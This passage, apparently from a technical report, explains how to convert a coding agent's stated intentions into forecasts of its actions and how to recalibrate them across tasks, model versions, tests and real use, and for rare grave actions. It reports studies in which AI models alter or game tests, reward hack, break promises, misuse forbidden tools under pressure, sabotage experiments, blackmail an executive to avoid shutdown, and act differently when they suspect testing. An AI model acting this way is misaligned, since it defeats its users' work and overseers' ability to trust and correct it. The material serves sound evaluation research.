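Advice and submission are both short, but only submission changes the code. If length weakens the link between stated preference and action, the slope should be about the same for these two and lower for the whole job. If the link depends on how closely the action resembles a statement, the slope should already be lower for submission than for advice. The submission prompt names the altered test as an option, which may change how often the agent chooses it, so only runs of the whole job can supply the intercept for forecasts of ordinary work.

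## Changes of context, deployment and model version

Once the engineer has fitted a line to some of the coding agent's repair jobs, the company will want forecasts for jobs that nobody has run yet. Those jobs may involve different code, tighter deadlines or a newer version of the agent. Some of these changes leave the line usable, some require a new intercept, and some make the line unusable until the engineer refits it.

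### What can change

In this example, an agent alters the test in 6 percent of runs after saying "no chance" and in 20 percent after saying "a small chance". When the engineer fitted the line, the agent said "no chance" for 90 percent of jobs. Each later row of the table changes one thing.

| What has changed | Share of "no chance" answers | Action rate after "no chance" | Action rate after "a small chance" | Base rate | Remedy |
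|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 percent | 6 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent | None |
| The mix of statements | 50 percent | 6 percent | 20 percent | 13 percent | None |
| The level | 90 percent | 11 percent | 33 percent | 14 percent | New intercept |
| The relation | 90 percent | 15 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent | New fit |

If only the mix of answers changes, the fitted line still works. The agent says "a small chance" more often, so the average forecast rises to 13 percent without any correction. In the row where the level changes, the odds of the action have doubled after both answers, and adding ln 2 (0.69) to the intercept corrects the forecasts. A new intercept alone can't correct for a change in the relation between answers and actions, because adding a constant leaves the forecasts in the same order. The engineer must also re-estimate the slope, which may now be close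 to zero.

The base rate roughly doubles in all three cases, so it can't show what has happened. To find out, the engineer can collect some new runs and fit

logit(p) = δ + γ × (log-odds of the old forecast)

If δ is near 0 and γ is near 1, the old line still holds. If γ is near 1 but δ is not near 0, the level has changed. If γ is far from 1, the relation has changed.

Doctors face the same problem when they use a prediction model at a new hospital. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) advises fitting a new intercept when the only difference is how common the outcome is, and a new curve when the errors follow a consistent pattern. It advises against recalibration when the errors are erratic.

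When the mix of jobs changes, the fitted mapping stays accurate only if the agent's statements reflect the change. An agent that says "no chance" about everything will also say it about harder jobs, and if it cheats more on those, the mapping will underestimate how often it cheats. Since models' statements have so far been poor predictors of their actions, most changes in a company's work will probably require refitting at least the intercept.

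### Correcting the intercept

The corrected forecast is

logit(p) = δ + a + b × logit(s)

where *a* and *b* keep their old values. The engineer chooses δ so that the forecast number of actions in the new data equals the observed number. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model* (2023) corrects a model of people's risk of cannabis use disorder this way, by running a logistic regression in which the old log-odds have a fixed coefficient of 1 and the intercept is the only free number. As *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) points out for a similar correction, it can improve calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged.

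To compute δ, the engineer needs the stated intentions for all the new jobs but only the total number of actions. An audit might find 30 altered tests in a month's work without recording which jobs they came from, and the engineer could still compute δ. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) shows that adding one constant to all the log-odds to match a known total gives a good approximation to the exact probabilities given that total.

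A shortcut that needs no software is to multiply all the predicted odds by the same number. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) describes a model of pain after surgery that predicted an average risk of 57.7 percent for a new group of patients, of whom 36.1 percent had pain. The observed odds were 0.414 times the predicted odds, so the researchers proposed multiplying every patient's odds by 0.414. This greatly improved calibration, but it is only approximate, because multiplying every patient's odds by a number doesn't multiply the odds of the average risk by the same number. The difference grows when forecasts vary widely.

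The precision of δ depends mainly on how many times the engineer has observed the action. When the action is rare, the standard error of δ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that count.

| Observed actions | 95 percent range for the true odds, relative to the estimate | Runs needed if the action rate is 6 percent | Runs needed if it is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 to 1.9 times | 170 | 500 |
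| 25 | 0.68 to 1.5 times | 420 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.2 times | 1,700 | 5,000 |

These figures assume independent runs, so they are too optimistic if many runs come from the same few jobs. Ten actions are enough to detect a fivefold change, and 25 are a reasonable minimum for a correction that someone will rely on. Checking the slope as well takes more actions. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) found that detecting a need for recalibration took an effective sample size of about 100, which in medical statistics usually means 100 people with the outcome, in simulations where 10 percent of people had the outcome.

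### From appliances to cars

Juster's survey provides real data for trying a transfer. The line fitted to household appliances, with an intercept of −2.32 and a slope of 0.46, converts a stated twelve-month purchase probability into a six-month purchase rate. The same households used the same card to state their chances of buying a car within twelve months. Juster reports 447 such answers, of which 293 were zero and 21 were ten.

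The appliance line, applied to those answers, predicts that 5.4 percent of households will buy a car within six months, but 17 percent did (67 of the roughly 395 households whose car-buying the survey tracked). A firm that used the line unchanged, as firms do with conversion rates from similar products, would have expected less than a third of the actual sales.

A δ of 1.53 is needed to match the 17 percent. It multiplies all the odds by 4.6 and moves the intercept to −0.79. The shortcut would have multiplied the odds by only 3.6, giving a forecast of about 14 percent.

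| Stated chance of buying a car within twelve months | Appliance line | With the new intercept | Households that bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.8 percent | 7.7 percent | 7.0 percent (18 of 256) |
| Above zero | 12.2 percent | 34.5 percent | about 35 percent (49 of about 139) |
| All | 5.4 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent |

The corrected line predicts about 20 purchases among the households that answered zero, close to the actual 18. The new intercept guarantees the right total but not the right split between the two groups, so this close match suggests that the slope from appliances also suits cars. However, a check with two groups gives little information about the shape of the curve among answers above zero.

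This was also an easy transfer, since the same people answered on the same card in the same interview. The correction also used the 67 car purchases, which a forecaster would not have had in advance. A forecaster might have substituted data from Juster's earlier pilot in a Detroit suburb. Households there put their chance of buying a car within six months at 17 percent on average, and 22 percent bought one. In the main survey the figures were 12 and 17 percent. The two surveys used different scales and kinds of sample, but people underestimated their car purchases by a similar amount in both. Car purchases in the pilot might therefore have been a better guide to the intercept for cars than appliance purchases in the main survey.

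### Combining stated and revealed preferences

Travel forecasters have a theory of why a slope might transfer when an intercept doesn't. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published models that combine what travellers say they would choose with what they actually choose. Surveys can cover options that don't exist yet, such as a new train line, while records of trips show the true level of demand.

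In a simple version with two options, let V be the part of one option's advantage that affects statements and actions alike, such as a shorter journey or a lower fare. Statements and actions each have a constant of their own, c₁ and c₂, for everything else that favours the option. Statements also have a scale factor μ, which is small if the answers are noisy:

logit(s) = μ × (V + c₁)

logit(p) = V + c₂

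Solving the equation for statements for V and substituting it into the equation for actions gives

logit(p) = (c₂ − c₁) + (1/μ) × logit(s)

This is the logit mapping, with a = c₂ − c₁ and b = 1/μ. The slope depends on how noisy the answers are, and the noise may stay the same if the same people answer the same kind of question. The constants reflect whatever the model leaves out, such as habit or the number of old cars that break down, so they can differ between products and places. Forecasters therefore keep the weights on time and price estimated from both sources and re-estimate the constants on market data. Juster's appliances and cars fit this pattern.

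The derivation depends on V being the same in both equations. If a tight deadline makes the coding agent more likely to alter a test but doesn't change what it says it will do, the deadline belongs only in the equation for actions. The intercept then varies with the deadline, so a single line can't fit jobs with different deadlines.

### One model in different tasks

A model's rate of action can change greatly from one set of tasks to another. One example is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published rates for OpenAI's o3, which is now long out of date. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a suite of software and research tasks. On another suite, RE-Bench, it did so in at least 30 percent of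 runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

The intercept of a line fitted on HCAST would have to rise by about 4.1 to fit RE-Bench, a far larger change than the move from appliances to cars required. The shift could not have been predicted from the models' statements, because they disavowed cheating when asked. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its own cheating plans fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. METR also presented one task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have realized the story was false.

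Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, collected statements and actions from the same models. Seven models each stated what they would do in 200 written dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the results look clean. They answered half as themselves and half while imagining human impulses. The models also worked as coding agents on 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or rewrote its program to satisfy the faulty test.

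| Model | Shortcuts chosen in the dilemmas | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 240 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 |

Four models never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but their cheating rates on the coding tasks ranged from 0 to 86 percent. Across 21 combinations of model and level of pressure, the rank correlation between statements and actions was 0.08. The dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, so this is not a fair test of how well a closely matched question would predict cheating. But models that give the same denials can cheat at very different rates, so a mapping fitted to one of them can't be used for another.

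When the instructions told the agents that they had repeatedly failed, cheating among GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen rose from 68 to 86 percent, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67 percent. A note that a human auditor would review every file change cut Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60, and GPT-5.6's from 97 to 75 percent, but had no clear effect on the other three models that cheated. These breakdowns are exploratory. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, neither pressure in general nor the auditor note had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

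The largest effect came from one sentence that told the agents to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave the test failing and explain the conflict. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs. A line fitted before the sentence was added would have wrongly forecast frequent cheating. METR gave o3 instructions such as not to cheat, with almost no effect, perhaps because METR didn't tell the model what to do instead, although the models and tasks also differed.

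Context also changes statements. Ozer and Nti gave the models a questionnaire that measures impatience through choices between a small sum now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure multiplied the measured impatience by 2.8 in a new conversation, and by 12.6 when it followed an earlier round of the same questions. This is another reason to ask about intentions at the same point in every conversation.

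### Tests and real use

Even if the jobs and instructions stay the same, the agent may recognise the runs used for fitting as tests. This *evaluation awareness* makes the fitting data less representative of the conditions in which the company uses the line. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it assumes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The engineer can't simply add a safety margin in one direction, because the resulting error could be in either.

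In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported an experiment in which Claude had to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In the scenarios, set at fictional companies, a model could, for example, blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Claude misbehaved more in runs where it said the situation was real than in runs where it said it was a test. If the coding agent is similar, a line fitted in tests will underestimate misbehaviour in real use. But the comparison groups runs by what Claude said, so it can't establish that Claude's belief caused the behaviour.

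Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes some by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which removing this awareness reliably increased the model's misbehaviour.

Later observations are less uniform. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't say so. These are too few runs to rule out that sabotage is much more common, or much less common, when the model says it might be in a test. The researchers caution against reading the rates as estimates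 for real use because they had searched for scenarios that provoke such behaviour.

The fitted line can still hold when the agent suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a repair job looks like a trap because of what it asks for, it will look like a trap in real use too, and the measured action rate still applies. An artificial file name or an empty company directory exists only in the test, so suspicion from that source can make the measured rate wrong for real use. By the same reasoning, the agent can recognise the question about its intentions as a test without invalidating the line, provided that the engineer asks it the same way in fitting and in use.

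A model's awareness of being tested is hard to correct for because nobody can measure it reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* treats this as a possible complication, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

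### Replaying real work

The most direct way to close the gap between testing and deployment is to test the model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model. After its release, they used the same automated graders to measure that misbehaviour in real conversations.

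One study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. Its forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time.

One of the methods compared with replay closely resembles the logit mapping. For each of nine kinds of forbidden content, it fits a straight line on logarithmic scales from earlier models' results on deliberately difficult prompts to their real rates. The line was then applied to GPT-5.4, and replay gave better estimates for six of the nine. A simpler method, which assumes that the rate will stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as replay overall because many rates had hardly changed. Replay was better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed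 by at least half.

The largest error was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An engineer who tests an agent with tools slightly different from the product's could make a similar error.

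GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests far less often than it did traditional tests. When asked to classify records of its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real ones.

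A single reply is not enough for the coding agent, because it may take hundreds of steps before it alters a test. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed coding work by OpenAI's staff, using another model to simulate the tools. When they gave the simulating model a copy of the code and examples of real tool responses, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

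A company that can replay its own repair jobs in this way gets action rates directly, so it needs stated intentions less. The fitted line would still be useful for jobs that are too expensive to replay, if the agent's statements turn out to be informative. The replayed jobs would be good data for fitting it.

### A new version of the model

When a developer updates a model, the agent may behave differently even if the company using it has changed nothing about its jobs. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 9 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by less than half, so an old intercept will sometimes still work after an update. Training can also change behaviour in ways that no single correction would fix.

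In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. They used versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

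| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 4.2 |

Between the early and the late version, the odds of the agent breaking its promise rose tenfold when it expected its grader to reward completion and fell by a factor of about three when it expected the grader to reward honesty. An engineer who corrected the intercept using runs with the honesty expectation would lower the forecasts, but jobs with the completion expectation needed much higher ones. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports. It was weaker on some ordinary coding tests, and OpenAI's usual safety training might have reduced it.

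These results also make evaluation awareness a bigger problem for the mapping. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it, and the engineer can't easily reproduce that belief in their runs.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, in which a model earns rewards for results that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics and coding problems. The models were tested in eight settings. In one, for instance, a model could log an invalid sale to reach its quota. The training raised the average rate of exploiting the rules by 32 to 170 percent, depending on the pair. The increase averaged 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, and in one setting the rate didn't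 rise. After an update of this kind, the engineer would need a separate correction for each kind of behaviour.

A company can't replace new runs with a comparison of published rates. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence such rates, so a company can't tell from this result how much to raise its own intercept.

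### Monitoring the line in use

The engineer needs a routine that catches these changes while the line is in use:

1. For every job in a regular random sample, log the model version, instructions, tools, exact question, stated intention, forecast and outcome.
2. Each month, compare the number of actions in the sample with the sum of the forecasts. If 500 independent runs have a forecast total of 30 actions, chance alone will nearly always produce between 14 and 46. A narrower band of 20 to 40 would raise at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.
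3. If the count falls outside the band, fit δ and γ to the recent runs. If γ is compatible with 1 and there are at least 25 actions, correct the intercept. If γ is clearly different from 1, collect new paired data and fit the whole line again.
4. Run the fit for δ and γ every few months even without an alarm, because a change in the relation can leave the total unchanged.
5. After a new model version or a change to the instructions or tools, stop issuing forecasts until the agent has repeated a fixed set of earlier jobs. Ask about those jobs again as well, since the update may have changed the statements.

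The monthly check matters even without an announced update. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over a single model's lifetime than between models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

The engineer should stop using the line if the agent starts giving nearly every job the same answer, the range for a newly fitted slope includes zero, the errors are erratic, or the line no longer beats the recent base rate on jobs left out of the fit. In any of these cases, the recent base rate for each kind of job is the better forecast, and the engineer can calculate it from runs already being logged.

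## High stakes, rare actions and statements that have consequences

The monitoring routine needs observed actions, but the actions that worry people most may never appear in testing, and an engineer can't let a real disaster happen to collect data on it. These actions also have higher stakes than an altered test, and a model's answers about them are more likely to influence whether anyone is allowed to use the model.

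### Statements that cost nothing

Economists estimate the value of things that have no market price, such as a cleaner lake, by asking people how much they would pay for them. When nothing depends on the answer, people tend to name a larger sum than they pay when the money is real. Economists call this difference *hypothetical bias*.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only comparisons that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real payment, 83 in total from 28 studies. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. The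 ten most extreme comparisons averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common. Dividing every stated sum by the mean ratio would correct most of them far too much.

The overstatement grew with the sum. Their simplest curve for converting stated into actual payments is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × (ln(stated))²

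It turns a stated $7.18 into $3.89, a ratio of 1.8, and a stated $26.55 into $10.24, a ratio of 2.6. A researcher who applied the cheaper item's ratio to the more expensive item would predict about $14, which is 40 percent too high.

One remedy is the *certainty correction*, in which the researcher asks everyone who says yes how sure they are and counts only the sure ones. If 40 of 100 people say they would pay $20 and 25 of them are sure, the forecast is 25 buyers. In nine studies that tried a correction, the median ratio was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it. Those figures pool certainty corrections with other methods, such as reminding people of their budgets, so they don't show how much the certainty correction contributes.

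The coding agent's less trustworthy answer is usually "no", so the engineer would accept only confident denials. This doesn't help if the agent denies everything with equal confidence, as many models do. If its confidence varies, the engineer can add that confidence to the regression as another term instead of choosing a cut-off.

### What a model could pay with

When people pay real money, they lose something they value, and their choice takes effect. That loss is hard to reproduce for a language model. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a prize would fund an outcome they preferred. Wang and colleagues argue that the work itself can replace money, because a model that has to do the task it picks has a reason to pick the one it prefers. This works for choices between tasks, but it gives the coding agent no stake in whether a company's software fails.

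In the paired data on altered tests, the agent's choices take effect, since the engineer compares what the agent says with what it does to a working copy of the code. But an engineer wouldn't give the agent real customer records to find out whether it leaks them, so the consequences of grave actions have to be simulated. The behaviour in the data may then be as hypothetical as the statement. Telling the agent that the consequences are real doesn't solve this, because it may not believe it, as METR suspected of o3.

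### Pressure on the same choice

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent the same choice under increasing pressure. The agent had two tools for its task, and its instructions forbade one and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as a deadline, a financial loss or its own replacement. The senders ranged from automated systems to board members. A scenario counted as misuse if the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

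Across 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, average misuse was 18.6 percent without pressure and 46.9 percent by the end of the messages. Five of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse by the highest pressure | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 percent | 10.5 percent | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 percent | 12.2 percent | 1.3 |
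| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 percent | 77.8 percent | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 percent | 46.1 percent | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 percent | 75.2 percent | 0.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equal without pressure but differed greatly under it, so an engineer can't apply one model's correction for pressure to another.

Some of the increase comes from giving the agent more chances. The test has 13 levels, including the one without pressure. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had misused the tool at its starting rate of 3.7 percent on every level, it would have done so at least once in at most 39 percent of scenarios. The observed 78 percent is twice that, so the pressure or the repeated errors must have made misuse more likely. For o3, the same calculation gives up to 25 percent, so the extra chances alone could explain its rise to 10.5 percent.

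Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, and over 99 percent of the answers were no. This question is about permission, so a model can answer correctly and still break the rule. The tool's name mattered more than the models' knowledge of the rule. When the researchers gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name and kept the warnings, misuse by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

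The experiment varies the pressure on the agent but not the gravity of the harm. To vary the gravity alone, the engineer could give the coding agent the same failing test, code and deadline twice, and change only what the software is for. In one version it schedules football matches, and in the other it sets doses for a hospital's infusion pumps. With *g* equal to 1 for the pump and 0 for the football schedule, the mapping becomes

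logit(p) = a + b × logit(s) + c × g + d × g × logit(s)

If *c* and *d* are near zero, one line fits both cases. A negative *c* with *d* near zero would mean the agent is more careful with the pump than its statements suggest.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose the agent takes a grave action in none of *n* independent runs. If its true action rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

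p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new kinds of operation. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

| Clean runs | Upper 95 percent limit | Actions this would mean in 100,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
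| 30 | 9.5 percent | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 |

The runs must be independent and resemble real use.

A clean record is much weaker evidence against a rare action than against a fairly common one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark. If the model gives no harmful answers, the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent rise by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful answer would instead shift them by a factor of 1.5 towards the higher rate.

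Replaying real conversations also has a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Fitting when an action never happens

If the engineer gives each kind of action its own coefficient and the agent never leaks data in 300 runs, the log-likelihood for leaks is 300 × ln(1 − p), where *p* is the fitted probability of a leak. This keeps rising as *p* falls towards zero, so the best coefficient is minus infinity, which implies that leaks are impossible. Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, call this problem separation, and it can also make a slope grow without limit. Software usually stops at some large negative number and reports a huge standard error.

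David Firth's method prevents this by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood. As the software manual *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression* (2023) explains, the penalty is equivalent to a standard Bayesian starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior. For a single kind of action with *k* cases in *n* runs, the estimate becomes

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

This amounts to adding half a run with the action and half a run without it, so no leaks in 300 runs gives an estimated rate of 0.17 percent. Williams and colleagues used the same formula so that they could compare predicted and actual rates when one of the counts was zero. When a model always chose the shorter or always the longer of two tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly added two invented choices, one for the shorter task and one for the longer, at both ends of the range of lengths. This kept the fitted curve finite.

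The half-actions that Firth's method adds accumulate across kinds of action. Suppose the engineer tests ten kinds of action in 300 runs each, and sees 6 cases of one kind and none of the other nine. Firth's method then forecasts 11 actions in the same runs, not 6. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) shows that this overestimate is worst when there are few events and many coefficients, which is where people most need the method. It proposes re-estimating the intercept so that the forecast total matches the observed total. Here that multiplies all the odds by 0.54. The forecast for each of the nine unseen kinds falls from 0.17 to 0.09 percent, but the forecast for the only kind that occurred also falls, from 2.2 to 1.2 percent, which is below its observed rate of 2 percent.

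A Bayesian fit lets the engineer replace the standard starting assumption with knowledge of similar agents. If those agents leak data in about 2 percent of runs, and the engineer gives that rate the weight of 100 runs, 300 clean runs lower the estimate to 2 / 400, or 0.5 percent. That is three times the estimate from Firth's method, entirely because the starting assumption is different. With so few events, the engineer has to state the assumption and try others.

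*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit of 1 percent as the probability, to avoid the choice, can mislead when the number goes into a further calculation. For example, suppose the engineer checks the same 300 runs for ten kinds of misbehaviour and finds none. Adding up the ten upper limits gives a 10 percent risk of some misbehaviour per run, but the upper limit for that risk is still 1 percent, because all 300 runs were free of all ten kinds.

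### From mild actions to grave ones

With so little data on grave actions, the engineer may want to fit the line on common, mild ones and extend it. The extension magnifies any error in the slope, even if the same line holds for both. Suppose the mild actions have stated probabilities around 10 percent, the line gives 11 percent there, and the slope is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. For a grave action with a stated probability of 0.1 percent, the forecast is 2.9 percent with a slope of 0.3 and 0.45 percent with a slope of 0.7.

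There is also little reason to expect one line to fit both minor and serious actions. A developer may train a model heavily to disavow leaking data but barely train it to disavow sloppy tests, and the training may change what the model says more than what it does. The causes can also differ. For example, an agent might alter tests because jobs are tedious but leak data only after an unusual instruction. In PropensityBench, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4 percent of biosecurity scenarios and 31 percent of cybersecurity scenarios at the highest pressure. The tasks differed in many ways besides severity, but a line fitted on one domain would have been badly wrong on the other.

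Extrapolation is difficult even within one kind of behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote many prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances, and estimated the probability *p* that each prompt would get them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To do this, they convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and use only the ten highest scores. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, and they extend this line to rarer prompts.

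For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. It underestimated the highest risk 72 percent of the time, while the line through the top ten scores did so 34 percent of the time. Ordinary prompts had dominated the bell curve's fit and were a poor guide to the extreme ones. The line's forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, although 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten.

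An average rate can hide the cases that carry most of the risk. Suppose the coding agent has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking data on each of 999 jobs and a 20 percent chance on one. The average rate is 0.03 percent, and the one job accounts for two thirds of the expected leaks. A stated intention would be valuable if it identified that job, but we can't tell whether it does from a line fitted to the other 999.

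Newer methods are meant to measure rare actions directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples outputs from that version, and weights each harmful output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful output in 20 percent of runs, and each of those outputs is a thousandth as likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.02 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often rare events occur when a model works as an agent. Reweighting requires the probability of each whole output under both versions, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

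In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a severe behaviour using only the model's responses. They work up to it through increasing levels of severity, at each step searching near the prompts that produced the worst responses so far. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and a tenth of those reach the third, the severe behaviour has a probability of 0.1 percent. An estimate can take as few as 200 responses. But they tested only overlong and repetitive responses, which naturally vary in degree, and used prompts built from randomly chosen tokens. They warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

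If such methods eventually work for agents on realistic tasks, they could provide the action rates missing from the paired data. The engineer could then fit a line directly to data on high-stakes actions.

### When the statement decides something

Shoppers gain nothing by telling a survey that they won't buy. A model's developer may gain a great deal if the model says that it won't misbehave. The worry about using stated intentions in release decisions can be set out as an argument:

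1. A regulator or a large customer decides whether to accept a model by converting its statements with a line fitted to earlier models.
2. The developer benefits from acceptance and knows roughly which statements lead to it.
3. It is possible to make the statements more reassuring without improving the actions to match.
4. The developer chooses between training methods or versions of the model partly by whether they pass.

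If all four hold, accepted models will tend to make more reassuring statements than earlier models with the same action rates. A line fitted to the earlier models will then forecast action rates that are too low for the accepted ones.

Premise 3 has the most evidence behind it, since Blandfort and Pawar got more reassuring answers just by asking models about themselves instead of about AI agents in general. Premise 4 doesn't require an intention to deceive. Suppose a developer picks the most reassuring of 20 versions of a model that all have identical action rates, and whose stated log-odds differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen version's stated log-odds will be about 1.9 below the average. With a slope of 0.5, its forecast odds will be about 40 percent of the true ones.

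The conclusion fails if premise 3 is false. Training that makes a model's statements more reassuring might improve its actions just as much, in which case the line fitted before the training would still be right. Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy results, in which questions about independent judgement seemed to make models stand firm, show that statements and actions can change together. Collecting paired data before and after the training would show whether they do here.

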